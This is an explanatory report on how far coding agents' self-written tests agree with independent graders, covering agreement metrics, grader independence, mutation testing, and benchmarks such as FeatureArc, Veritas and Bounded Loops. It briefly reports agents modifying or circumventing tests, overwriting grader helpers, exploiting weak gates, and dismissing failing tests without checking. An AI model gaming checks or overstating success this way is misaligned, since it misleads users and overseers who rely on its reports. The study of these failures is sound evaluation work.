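# When an AI agent's own tests and an independent oracle disagree: verifier agreement in code and optimisation tasks

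## What are an agent's own tests, and what is an independent oracle?

A coding agent is a language model that can use a computer to read and edit files, run programs and read their output. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. People give these agents whole tasks, such as fixing a reported bug or speeding up a slow routine, and the agent often has to find out for itself whether it has succeeded. Many agents do this by writing and running tests, so the same agent produces both the work and the evidence that the work is good. Researchers can compare that evidence with the verdict of a grader that the agent did not write and cannot change. The two sometimes disagree, and how far anyone should trust an agent's report of success depends on when and why they do.

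### The agent loop

Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe the agent loop as a cycle in which the model calls a tool, acts on what comes back and calls the next one, until it reaches a stop condition. The condition may be a final response, an achieved goal or a time limit. (Since mid-2026 developers have also used "loop" for an outer structure that a person designs to start and restart agents. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, keeps the two apart, and only the inner cycle matters here.)

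On an ordinary bug fix, the agent usually starts by reading the task and the surrounding code and settling on an interpretation of the task. It edits the code, then writes a check, often a throwaway script, and runs it. If the result looks wrong, it revises the code, or sometimes the check, and runs the check again. If the result looks right, it may try a few more cases before submitting.

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) model an agent that receives a specification S and perhaps some visible tests T<sub>v</sub>. The agent forms its own interpretation Ŝ of S, uses Ŝ to write a program P and a set of tests T<sub>b</sub>, and keeps working until P passes both T<sub>v</sub> and T<sub>b</sub>. This stopping condition does not include S, so if Ŝ differs from S, P can pass every test in T<sub>b</sub> even though both the program and the tests are wrong.

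Agents vary widely in how much testing they do. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 recorded runs of six models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. The models worked in mini-SWE-agent, a program that gives a model little more than a command line. Its prompt recommends testing edge cases and leaves the rest to the model. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote at least one test file on 83.6% of the tasks and Kimi K2 Thinking on 97.6%. GPT-5.2 did so on only 2.4%, yet it solved 71.8% of the issues, compared with 74.4% for Opus. GPT-5.2 may have checked its work in other ways, because the count covers only new files with test-like names and leaves out inline commands and the project's existing tests. In runs with test files, the agent wrote the first one about 40% of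 the way through and the last near 80%, so code and tests were changing during the same part of the run.

In its files for the issues it solved, Opus wrote on average about 20 print statements and 5 assertions, which compare a value with an expected one and fail if the two differ. Prints outnumbered assertions for all five models that wrote enough files to compare. An assertion passes or fails when it runs, but a print only shows a value, and the agent has to judge whether it looks right. The term *self-written verifier* therefore has to cover any tests, scripts or metrics that an agent writes to judge its own work, even if they don't look like a formal test suite.

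### The oracle problem

A test needs an input and a way to judge the output. Inputs are comparatively easy to generate, but judging the output is harder because someone has to know the right answer first. Testing researchers call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. They call the difficulty of obtaining one the oracle problem.

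Barr, Harman and colleagues (2014), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define an oracle as a partial function that takes what a tester does to a program and what the tester observes in return, and gives true or false. It is partial because it may give no value for some cases. For a program that should square its input, the oracle accepts an input *i* and output *o* exactly when *o* = *i*². This check is trivial to automate once the intended behaviour is known. That knowledge may come from a formal specification, an earlier version of the program, or the general rule that a crash is a fault. Where none of these is enough, the final source is a person who knows informally what the program is for.

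A "ground truth" oracle *G* always gives the right answer, but nobody can know it outside the most trivial cases. An oracle *D* is sound if everything it accepts is truly correct (*D* implies *G*), and complete if it accepts everything that is truly correct (*G* implies *D*). In general, no usable oracle is both sound and complete.

In this general sense, an agent's own assertions are also an oracle, with expected values based on the agent's interpretation of the task. To compare the agent's verdict with an outside one, this report uses *oracle* more narrowly to mean a grader outside the agent whose verdict a study takes as the reference. On SWE-bench Verified, the oracle is the official harness, which runs issue-specific and regression tests on the final patch. Such a grader is a proxy for *G*. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles as heuristics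 that are useful but sometimes point to the wrong decision.

### A median function

Take an invented task: return the median of a list of numbers, where the median of an even number of values is the mean of the two middle ones. An agent writes this:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

and tests it like this:

```python
assert median([7]) == 7
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
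assert median([5, 9, 1, 4, 8]) == 5
```

The function passes all of the agent's own tests. An independent oracle that tests it on `[1, 2, 3, 4]` fails it, because the expected output is 2.5 and the function returns 3. This is a *false acceptance*, in which the self-written verifier passes an output that the oracle fails.

All three of the agent's expected values are right, but the tests, taken as a partial function, are undefined for lists of even length. Anyone who takes the passing result to mean "the function works" is counting that gap as a pass. Some even-length tests would also have missed the bug. With `[1, 4, 4, 9]`, the two middle values are equal, so the faulty code correctly returns 4.

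Now suppose the agent misread the task and took the median of an even-length list to be the upper of the two middle values. It might well test such a list and write `assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3`. The faulty code passes again. The agent tested the relevant case this time, but its expected value is wrong in the same way as its code.

If the function correctly returns 2.5, that assertion produces the opposite error, because the test fails even though the code is fine. This is a *false rejection*: the self-written verifier fails an output that the oracle passes. In the vocabulary of Barr and his co-authors, the assertion is unsound because it accepts 3 and incomplete because it rejects 2.5. An agent that trusts the failing test will change working code and break it. Chen and colleagues note the risk that incorrect expectations about a program's behaviour can redirect a repair.

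Agents make mistakes of this kind on real software. *VerifierBench* (2026) measures how well agents write executable verifiers, and it documents some that impose conditions the task does not justify. One verifier, by Qwen3.7 Plus, treated an omitted optional argument as empty, although the documentation gave it a default value, so it could reject a correct solution that relied on the default. The agent had tested its verifier, but every solution it expected to pass supplied the argument explicitly, and more tests of the same sort would not have exposed the error.

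### Read-only, hidden, independent, correct

People call a grader "external" or "independent" for several reasons. A grader is *read-only* if the agent cannot change it, and *hidden* if the agent cannot see its tests or scores. It is *independent* if its expected answers do not come from the agent's assumptions about the task, and *correct* if its verdicts match what the task requires. A grader can have any one of these properties without the others.

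In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) use an experiment to separate whether a test is read-only from whether it is hidden. Their agents spend ten rounds rewriting a program that plays an Atari game, together with the tests for that program. In one condition, a fixed audit compares each new version with the current one on hidden games, and the agent learns only whether the audit accepted or rejected its version. Another condition, called "leaky-anchor", reveals the audit scores, so the audit is no longer fully hidden, although the agent still does not write it. A test can also be hidden without being read-only. If private tests run inside the agent's workspace and load a helper file that the agent can overwrite, the agent can change the result without ever seeing a test.

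Hidden graders also differ in how much they reveal to the agent. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents extend one software feature over several stages, does not show the agent whether a stage passed its hidden tests. The audit in the Atari experiment reveals one bit per round. Sion and April return a failing input and the requirement it violates, but withhold the test code. An agent that can query a hidden grader many times learns something about it each time, even though the agent can never edit the grader.

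Independence is the hardest of the four to establish, because file permissions don't show it. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) documents clear failures of independence among agents writing code for the finite-element method, which engineers use to compute how structures deform. The study examined 249 completed runs whose code had failed an independent benchmark. In 71 of them (28.5%), the code and the reference calculations the agent had used to verify it shared an unvalidated assumption or an error. The sample contains only failed runs, so 28.5% is not a rate for agents' work in general.

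Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not inherit the first one's interpretation of the task, for example by reading its code or reasoning. Sion and April borrow three dimensions of independence from the standards for safety-critical software: the verifier should not share the builder's context and perhaps not its model, the builder's own loop should not control the verifier, and the verifier's reward should not depend on the builder's success. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which found that separately developed versions of a program fail in correlated ways, so using different authors does not guarantee that their errors will be independent.

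Their own trial used three small web-style services with 46 planted faults. The builder's tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average. A verifier running the same model in a fresh context detected 95.4%; it wrote tests from the specification before seeing any code and added more afterwards. A verifier using another provider's model also detected 85.1%. I would not conclude much about model diversity from that, because the trial compared only one pair of models and the other provider's model may have been the weaker tester. The gain from a fresh context is better supported, though 34 of the 46 faults showed no difference between the builder and this verifier.

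A test's correctness doesn't depend on the other three properties. A grader can be read-only, hidden and written by someone else, and still check for something the task didn't require. In the median example, the agent's three odd-length tests were all correct, although the agent wrote them and could see and edit them. Deterministic checks can also be wrong. Macedo ranks checks on a five-level ladder, with deterministic ones such as assertions at the top and human approval at the bottom, but the ranking is based on how a check produces its result, not on whether the result is correct. An agent's assertion that the median of `[1, 2, 3, 4]` is 3 would be on the top level, even though the correct median is 2.5.

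### Tests the agent writes and tests it receives

Many studies of "self-testing" concern tests that the agent did not write. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) distinguishes the tests a project already has from those the agent adds alongside its changes. The agent can see both, but the project's developers usually wrote the existing tests before the agent started work, so a misreading by the agent cannot have shaped their expected values. Existing tests can still be unreliable evidence, because the agent can fit its code to the particular cases it sees and can edit the test files unless someone has locked them. Sion and April cite work on tasks whose tests contradict the specification, in which agents frequently modified or circumvented the tests.

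The labels in the literature do not keep this distinction. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, count a command as a "self-test" if it runs the repository's tests after the agent has changed something. They acknowledge that their detector can miss custom scripts, where much self-written checking happens. In *FeatureArc*, the "self-test" result is the outcome of the last test command, whoever wrote the tests. Sion and April define the "evaluation gap" as the pass rate on visible supplied tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests, which leaves out the builder's own tests. The Atari experiment is the only one in which the agent clearly maintains the whole test file itself. A figure from one of these set-ups is of little use in interpreting another until one knows who chose the expected values.

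### What agents use their own checks for

The most common use is deciding when to stop. Wang and colleagues observe that agents stop when their own tests pass. The link is looser in the runs that Yang and colleagues recorded, where the model Qwen3.6-27B issued 18 more commands on average after its first passing test. Most of those were further tests and cleanup, though, and in mini-SWE-agent it then submitted the patch it already had in 80–87% of the runs. (These are mostly the repository's tests, as above.)

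Generated tests can also be used to choose among candidate programs. The CodeT method has a model write many programs and tests, then ranks the programs by their agreement with the tests. In self-improving systems like the Atari agents, a score from self-written tests can determine whether a rewritten program replaces the old one. A wrong decision then affects every later round. Agents also cite their own passing tests when they report that a change is ready, often to a person who has seen neither the tests nor the cases they leave out.

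## How is agreement between the two measured?

The usual starting point is a two-by-two table. Researchers run the self-written verifier and the oracle on the same outputs and count how often each combination of verdicts comes up. Here is an invented batch of 1,000 programs, of which the oracle passes 800:

| | Oracle passes | Oracle fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written verifier passes | 760 | 120 | 880 |
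| Self-written verifier fails | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The two give the same verdict on the 760 programs that both pass and the 80 that both fail, so the *agreement rate* is 84%. The other 160 are 120 false acceptances and 40 false rejections. The *precision of a pass* uses only the top row. Of the 880 programs that pass the agent's tests, 760 (86%) also pass the oracle. Someone who receives a program with a note that its tests pass will usually care most about this number.

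A "false acceptance rate" depends on the denominator used. The 120 false acceptances are 12% of all the programs, 14% of those that passed the agent's tests and 60% of those that the oracle failed. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) divides by the defective outputs, which gives 60% here. It defines the false-reject rate as the share of conforming outputs that a checker rejects. The paper calls for publishing both rates, because a checker that rejects everything makes no false acceptances but is useless.

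An output counts as correct here if the oracle passes it. Let *s* be the share of correct outputs that the agent's tests pass (760 of 800, or 0.95) and *f* the share of wrong outputs that they pass (120 of 200, or 0.60).

An agreement rate of 84% sounds respectable, but two graders that pass most things will often agree even if neither verdict has anything to do with the program. Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to correct for this. Suppose the agent's tests passed 88% of programs at random and the oracle passed 80% at random. Both would pass 70.4% of the programs (0.88 × 0.80) and both would fail 2.4% (0.12 × 0.20), so they would agree on 72.8% by luck. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the graders actually cover:

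κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728) ≈ 0.41

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for anything worse.

### What studies count as agreement

"Verifier agreement" has no single established definition, and published figures measure different things. Scale AI's *verifier design for cua*, which concerns checkers for agents that operate a computer, reports 99.5% agreement between its verifiers and a judge, but only on the items the judge passed. That figure is *s*, with the judge as the reference. It leaves out the items the judge failed, which are the right-hand column of the table, so a verifier that passed everything would score 100%.

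The measured agreement also depends on whether it is counted per check or per attempt. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents, a verifier written in code and two language-model verifiers grade the same conversations one check at a time. One of the models matched the code on 737 of 744 checks, or 99%. If an attempt must pass all its checks to succeed, those seven mismatches could change the outcome of as many as seven of the 97 attempts. Similarly, one wrong assertion among ten is enough to fail an agent's whole test file.

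*VAmoS Part Deux* treats neither kind of verifier as the truth, which is a legitimate choice, but it leaves "false acceptance" without a reference to define it. The choice of reference can decide which grader looks bad. *Back to Basics* (2026) compares a model acting as judge with a set of task-specific verifiers on 3,689 episodes of agents using websites. The two agreed on 90.5% to 95.9% of episodes, depending on the agent. The judge alone passed 187 episodes, and the verifiers alone passed 81. Those 187 episodes count as false acceptances by the judge if the verifiers are the oracle, but as false rejections by the verifiers if the judge is. People audited a sample of the disagreements and usually found the stricter verdict wrong, whichever grader gave it. They sided with the judge on 34 of 36 episodes that only the judge had passed, and with the verifiers on 19 of 24 that only the verifiers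 had passed.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses a set-up much closer to a coding agent that judges its own work. The agent writes tests from the text of a bug report and uses them to guide its search for a fix, while the official SWE-bench tests only measure the final result. The table could be filled in from these two sets of verdicts, but the headline results count solved issues. The agent solved 32 of 52 with the self-written tests switched on and 29 with every such mechanism off, in one run each. That comparison measures whether the tests help the agent, which they could do even if they often disagreed with the oracle. A difference of three issues between single runs is also weak evidence that they help.

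### Harder tasks can lower agreement by themselves

Write *p* for the oracle's pass rate, the share of outputs that are correct. The agent's tests pass a share *s* of those, so both graders pass *p*·*s* of all outputs. The wrong outputs make up 1 − *p* of the total, and the tests fail a share 1 − *f* of them, so both graders fail (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). Adding the two gives

agreement = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

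and the precision of a pass follows in the same way:

precision = *p*·*s* / [*p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*]

On harder tasks, the same agent might write only 300 correct programs out of 1,000, with *s* still at 0.95 and *f* still at 0.60.

| | *p* = 0.80 | *p* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 760 | 285 |
| False acceptances | 120 | 420 |
| False rejections | 40 | 15 |
| Both fail | 80 | 280 |
| Agreement rate | 84% | 56.5% |
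| Precision of a pass | 86% | 40% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The tests are as accurate as before on both correct and wrong programs. Agreement falls because there are more wrong programs, which the tests judge less accurately than correct ones. Agreement changes with the oracle's pass rate, *p*, at a rate of *s* + *f* − 1, which is 0.55 here, so every ten-point fall in *p* lowers agreement by 5.5 points.

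With strict tests the effect is reversed, and agreement rises as *p* falls. If *s* is 0.45 and *f* is 0.05, the tests reject most correct programs and nearly all wrong ones, and the same drop in *p* from 0.80 to 0.30 raises agreement from 55% to 80%. A reader who saw only those two percentages would wrongly conclude that the agent tested better on the harder tasks, although *s* and *f* are unchanged.

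Kappa also depends on *p*, although people sometimes use it as if it did not. It is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *f*) divided by a term that also depends on *p*, and it shrinks towards zero when nearly all outputs are correct or nearly all are wrong. With the tests above and tasks so easy that *p* is 0.99, agreement is 94% and kappa is 0.11. If two benchmarks have different pass rates, a difference in kappa therefore partly reflects the benchmarks themselves.

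The factor *s* − *f* does not contain *p*, and at least one study uses it as its main score. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built 637 pairs of agent episodes, each with a deliberately faulty version and a clean control. They score a verifier by the share of faulty versions it flags minus the share of controls it flags, which is (1 − *f*) − (1 − *s*), or *s* − *f*. Their own verifier, a separate system that inspects an agent's actions and their results, flagged 97% of the faulty versions and 2% of the controls, so it scored 95 points. On the same measure, the invented agent scores 35 points in both columns of the table above.

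On real tasks, *s* and *f* are unlikely to stay constant. Harder tasks probably lead to subtler mistakes, and an agent that misreads a task can repeat the misreading in its tests, so *f* may well rise as *p* falls. A drop in agreement could then come from the fall in *p*, the rise in *f*, or both, and the agreement rate alone cannot separate them. The four counts can separate them, and readers can compute every other measure from these counts if a study reports them. Knowing *s* and *f* also makes it possible to correct a pass rate based on the agent's own tests.

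### When the agent stops at the first pass

If an agent submits only after its own tests pass, the bottom row of the table is empty, because no submitted output has failed those tests. Agreement, precision and the oracle's pass rate are then equal. If such an agent submits 100 patches and the oracle passes 72, agreement is 72%. An agent whose tests checked nothing would also show 72% if it submitted the same patches.

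When the self-written verifier passes every submitted output, kappa is zero, however good the tests are. The agreement expected by chance then equals the oracle's pass rate, 0.72, which is also the observed agreement, so kappa's numerator is zero. (If the oracle passes everything too, the denominator is also zero and kappa is undefined.) For the same reason, *s* and *f* both equal 1 among submitted outputs. Any false rejections happened earlier, when the agent rewrote or discarded correct code, so they don't appear in the submissions.

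The "evaluation gap" of Sion and April, the visible pass rate minus the hidden one, has the same problem. Applied to self-written tests, it equals false acceptances minus false rejections, as a share of all outputs, so the two kinds of error can cancel each other out. In the first batch above, the gap is 88% − 80%, or 8 points, although the verdicts differ on 16% of the programs. A batch with 100 errors of each kind would have no gap. If an agent stops only when its tests pass, the self-written pass rate is 100% and the gap is the share of outputs that fail the oracle.

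To assess the tests themselves, researchers need outputs that the stopping rule did not select. They can save the agent's intermediate versions and run both graders on each, or run the finished tests on a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs.

### Veritas and the missing verdicts

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used the fixed set. Agents wrote a verifier for a task from the task statement and the starting state of its environment, before any candidate solution existed. They saw no reference solution or official tests. They could not fit their checks to a particular program or a program to their checks, so the stopping effect does not arise. However, the results describe how agents write tests for other agents' work, which is a little different from how they judge their own.

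The main experiment held the model fixed at GLM-5.2 and varied the harness, the program around a model that gives it tools and instructions. It compared seven existing harnesses with Veritas, which adds a list of the evidence the verifier will receive, a library of domain rules and a short set of principles for writing checks. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the resulting verifiers judged 189 candidates from 33 tasks. Each candidate was a final state of the task environment, produced in one of four ways: running the reference solution, running nothing, running a shortened version of the reference solution, or corrupting an output file. The labels came from the official tests. Zhang and colleagues first removed ten candidates that had passed those tests despite violating the task.

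Some verifiers were missing or crashed, so they produced no verdict. To account for these cases, the paper defines κ* as kappa over all the certified candidates, with every missing verdict replaced by the opposite of the official label so that it always counts as an error.

For the harness called pi the choice decides everything. It gave no verdict on 67 of the 189 candidates. On the other 122 its kappa was 0.671, the best of any harness, while its κ* over all 189 was 0.048. The figure of 0.671 is a kappa and not a share of matching verdicts. That share follows, at least approximately, from the error rates that the paper lists by kind of candidate:

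| pi on Terminal-Bench | 122 judged candidates | All 189, missing verdicts counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Matching verdicts | about 105 | about 105 |
| Agreement rate | about 86% | about 56% |
| Agreement expected by chance | about 58% | about 53% |
| Kappa | 0.671 | 0.048 (κ*) |

The replacement rule penalises undelivered verifiers so heavily that a harness that delivered none on these candidates would score about −0.84, far below a coin toss. A κ* near zero therefore does not mean that pi's verifiers were guessing. κ* still matters to someone choosing a harness to produce verifiers in bulk, because an undelivered verifier is useless. For someone who already has a working verifier from pi, 0.671 is more relevant, but it may overstate the harness's performance. The missing verifiers may belong to the harder tasks, and they might not have judged as well as the rest.

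The Veritas harness left only 7 candidates without a verdict and reached a κ* of 0.465. Its verifiers rejected 97% of the environments in which nothing had been done and 89% of the shortened or corrupted candidates that the official tests also reject, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. As described above, strict tests like these show higher agreement when more of the outputs are wrong. Because of how the study built its candidates, only 67 of the 189 carried a passing label, and a batch with more correct solutions would probably have lowered the agreement rate.

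Verifiers also made false acceptances. One task from a set of scientific problems requires a function that locates damage in a plate from ultrasonic signals. The verifier written under the plain OpenCode harness checked that the function returned a coordinate inside the plate, so it passed a placeholder that always returned the centre. The Veritas verifier simulated damage at three known points, and the placeholder failed at the first.

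Veritas led the best existing harness by 0.03 to 0.08 in κ* on the four benchmarks that have an executable oracle. On one of these, the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, the runner-up was Claude Code, and two runs of Claude Code in the same configuration differed by 0.083. That difference is larger than Veritas's lead on the benchmark, so the lead may be noise. The wider spread is harder to attribute to noise, since the seven existing harnesses ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 on τ²-bench with the same model. Most of the candidates were constructed, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real attempts by agents may be harder to judge.

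### Planting faults to estimate false acceptance

The corrupted files in *Veritas* are an example of *mutation testing*, an old technique in which a researcher introduces a small fault into a working program and runs the test suite on the result, called a mutant. The *mutation score* is the share of these faults that the suite detects. The undetected share is an estimate of *f* that requires no sample of the agent's own mistakes. This estimate also works after an agent has stopped with all its tests passing, because the mutants replace the wrong programs that the stopping rule removed.

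The agent's three tests on lists of odd length can be run on altered copies of a correct version of the median function from the first section. Deleting the sort makes the function return 1 for `[3, 1, 2]`, and the tests catch the error. Deleting the branch for even lengths restores the original bug, but all three tests still pass. Changing the sort from ascending to descending keeps the middle of the list in place, so the median is the same for every input and no test could detect the change.

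Testers call this last kind an equivalent mutant. Counting it as a fault makes the tests look worse than they are, so people try to exclude such cases. Someone has to judge equivalence against the task's requirements. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that treating every mutant the tests fail to detect as equivalent removes every false acceptance from the sample, so the estimated false-acceptance rate is zero for any test suite.

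The estimate also depends heavily on which faults one plants. *AfterVibe* (2026) takes 72 coding tasks whose correct code passes both of the study's graders, and then varies only the code. One grader, a set of conditions that the finished code should meet, passed 0% of the code as it stood before the change, 1.4% of wrong code, and 47% of code from which a model had removed about half of the change. All three figures are estimates of *f* for the same checks. Because the study selected tasks whose correct code already passed, *s* is 100% by design, and the study does not measure false rejection.

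*Bounded Loops* shows how much a reassuring number can depend on the faults used to calculate it. Its checkers, called gates, come with a catalogue of 69 small jobs for agents, such as reconciling a ledger or adding required clauses to a contract. The agent doing the job cannot edit the gates, so they are not self-written tests, though an agent's own tests could be measured in the same way.

Bhardwaj and colleagues take an artifact that the gate has accepted, damage it and run the gate again. The type of damage determines the label before the gate runs. A build check stops the fault-generating code from reading or importing the gates, so that the faults are not tailored to them. Mechanical damage to one file cannot reproduce every kind of mistake, so five coding agents wrote another 38 faults. These agents saw each job's stated purpose but not its checker.

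The exercise turned up 47 defects in gates that had already passed review. One gate for the ledger job required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could have passed by deleting every transaction. The first measurements also had a problem much like pi's. For 84 of the 233 mechanically altered artifacts, the result was a message that the gate could not run. The calculation left out those cases, and the false acceptance rate among the rest looked perfect.

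After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged artifacts, so the 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance rate has an upper bound of 1.8%. But those same types of fault had guided the repairs, so Bhardwaj and colleagues froze the gates and tested them on a new family of faults. These keep an artifact's structure but remove its content, for instance by leaving a document's headings with no text beneath them. The gates accepted 21 of 67, but seven of the 21 were not faults. One job requires that tests contain no hard-coded pauses, and emptying the test functions had removed the pauses, so the gate correctly passed the result. That left 14 false acceptances out of 60, or 23.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.4% to 35.4%.

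The seven mislabelled cases matter nearly as much as the 14. If the labels had been trusted, the reported false acceptance rate would have been 31%, and someone might have "fixed" a correct gate. The 0% and 23.3% rates each apply to a particular family of faults, and neither family is a sample of the errors that agents actually make, so neither figure is a general false acceptance rate for these gates. Sion and April cite research in which the detection of mutants correlates with the detection of real faults. This supports using mutation scores to compare test suites, but it gives less reason to read an undetected share of 15% as a 15% chance that the next real bug will get through.

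A weaker version of the method takes almost no extra work. Sengupta accepts a self-written test only if it fails on the code before the fix. This rule rejects tests that would pass anything, and the known wrong output it needs is the unfixed program, which is already available with every bug report. *Veritas* similarly has a verifier rewritten if it accepted the untouched starting state. Neither check tests whether the verifier will accept a correct solution.

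### When the verdict is a number

Optimisation tasks produce a score, such as a speedup, so the two-by-two table works only if someone picks a threshold. The simplest replacement is the *score gap*, which is the agent's measured score minus the oracle's for the same output on the same scale. If an agent measures a speedup of 2.4 and the oracle measures 1.8, the gap is 0.6. The same gap matters much less at a speedup of 10, so for speedups the ratio of the two scores is often easier to interpret.

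The two scores can differ even when both measurements are accurate. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), agents speed up whole applications and can repeatedly call a public test that times their program on typically two inputs. After the run, a private verifier times the submission on typically four other inputs, which are often larger or freshly randomised. Because the benchmark supplies the public test, a gap between the scores would reflect how well the speedup carries over to new inputs, not the quality of a timing script the agent wrote.

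*Accelerate Bench* scores runtime only if a submission passes every correctness check, so a program that is fast because it skips part of the computation has no oracle speedup from which to calculate a gap. An average over the scored submissions would leave out these failures, which may be the worst disagreements, much as pi's judged subset left out the missing verifiers. Any report of the average therefore has to include the number of failures.

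A small average gap can also hide a useless score. Here are four invented versions of a program, with the agent's measured speedup and two possible sets of oracle results:

| Version | Agent's score | Oracle, case 1 | Oracle, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| C | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| D | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

In case 1 the agent overestimates every version by 0.2 but ranks them correctly. In case 2 the average gap is zero, but the ranking is reversed. An agent that keeps its highest-scoring version will keep D, which is the best choice in case 1 and the worst in case 2. *Rank correlation* captures this difference because it compares only the order of the two lists. It ranges from 1 for the same order, as in case 1, to −1 for the reverse order, as in case 2.

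Pearson's correlation measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line, and it can be noticeably higher than the rank correlation. In *VeriBench* (2026), a benchmark for code with formal proofs, a language-model judge scores how much of a reference set of theorems an agent's own theorems cover. The judge's Pearson correlation with five human raters was 0.52, and rose to 0.70 after a calibration step fitted a non-decreasing curve to its scores. The rank correlation was only about 0.32. Such a curve can stretch or compress the scale, but it cannot swap two items that the judge put in the wrong order. An agent choosing among versions of its own program needs them in the right order, so rank correlation is the more relevant measure.

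## How often does code that passes the agent's own tests fail the oracle?

The failure rate depends mostly on how often the agent's code is correct in general. In one large benchmark, 47% of the work that ended on a passing test failed the hidden tests, compared with only 8% in another. But in both, work that had passed the agent's last test run was only slightly more likely to be correct than the agent's work overall.

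### FeatureArc

The 47% comes from FeatureArc, in which Wang and colleagues had ten coding agents build software features in stages. In one task, the agent first writes a function that starts a run, then a function that calls it and waits for the result, and then adds file uploads. The benchmark has 73 such tasks with 263 stages, from repositories in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. Each agent tried every task once, for a total of 2,630 stage attempts. Nine of the agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, ran in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex. Each agent kept the same session for the whole task and received one specification at a time. It was not told if it got a stage wrong, and the next stage started from the faulty code.

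The oracle for each stage is a set of hidden feature tests that fail on the reference code before the change and pass on it afterwards. Another hidden suite checks that older behaviour still works, but the rates below do not depend on it. The agent's own verdict is the result of its last test command, which may have run the agent's tests or the repository's. Three language models read the record of each attempt and labelled that result.

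The agents ended 73.8% of attempts on a passing test, and 52.7% of those attempts passed the hidden feature tests. Of all attempts, 50.4% passed. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Last test command | Hidden tests pass | Hidden tests fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 1,023 | 918 | 1,941 |
| Failed | 166 | 201 | 367 |
| No clear result | 137 | 185 | 322 |
| Total | 1,326 | 1,304 | 2,630 |

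Without the 322 unclear cases, the two verdicts agree 53% of the time, and kappa is about 0.04. Someone who ignored the tests and assumed every attempt had worked would have been right 51.5% of the time. The last test run passed for 86% of the correct attempts (*s*) and 82% of the wrong ones (*f*), so a pass is weak evidence that the code is correct. Measurement error may explain some of the weak agreement. A person who labelled 179 test results without seeing the existing labels matched them on 163. Mislabelled results would shrink a real difference somewhat, but they would not reduce a large one to four points.

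Code that passes the agent's own tests fails the oracle much more often when an earlier stage has failed. Of the 713 attempts that followed a failure and still ended on a passing test, 24.5% passed the hidden feature tests, compared with 71.3% after a stage that had passed. The agents' tests are about equally uninformative in both situations, but after a failure there is more wrong code for them to pass. Agents get only 22.6% of stages right after a failure, against 70.2% after a pass. If *s* stays at 0.86 and *f* at 0.82, the precision formula from the previous section predicts hidden-test pass rates of 23% and 71%, very close to the observed rates.

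That should not reassure a user much, because a passing test on the stage after a mistake is wrong three times out of four. By the same labelling method, the agents never noticed the earlier mistake in 94.9% of the stages that followed one. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those.

### Comparing agents on the same stage

The code was correct in 52.7% of attempts that ended on a passing test and 45.2% of those that ended on a failing one. Differences in stage difficulty could produce this 7.5-point gap even if the tests detected nothing. Suppose agents make 100 attempts at an easy stage, with 80% correct, and 100 at a hard stage, with 20% correct. They end on a passing test in 90 of the easy attempts and 50 of the hard ones, and within each stage correct and incorrect code are equally likely to pass. When the stages are pooled, 59% of attempts with passing tests are correct,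 compared with 30% of those with failing tests, only because passing tests are more common on the easy stage.

Wang and colleagues remove this effect by comparing agents that worked on the same stage of the same task. They keep the 161 stages on which some agents finished with a passing test and others with a failing one. They then calculate each group's success rate on each stage and average across stages with equal weight. The average success rate is 52.9% after a passing test and 47.9% after a failing one.

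This is the fairer test for anyone who has asked for a particular feature and wants to know whether the code works, because it compares attempts at equally difficult requests. (Someone who knows nothing about the request does learn a little from a pass, because the request was probably easier.) However, the comparison does not hold the agent fixed, so part of the five-point gap could come from stronger agents finishing with passing tests more often. The gap is also imprecise because it rests on at most 367 attempts with failing tests, or just over two per stage. Its direction varies by agent. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 68.6% of the time after a passing test and 68.1% after a failing one, GPT-6 Astra 54.5% and 46.4%, and Kimi K3 44.9% and 48.0%.

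The attempts with failing tests are also an unusual group, because an agent normally keeps working until its tests pass. In 321 of the 367 cases, the agent stopped because it had decided that the failure was unrelated or had existed before. It first ran the same test on the stage's starting code to check this only 23 times. Some of these dismissals must have been correct, given that 45.2% of the attempts passed the hidden tests. The small gap describes the last test result before an agent stops, so it leaves out earlier failures that may have led the agent to find and fix real bugs.

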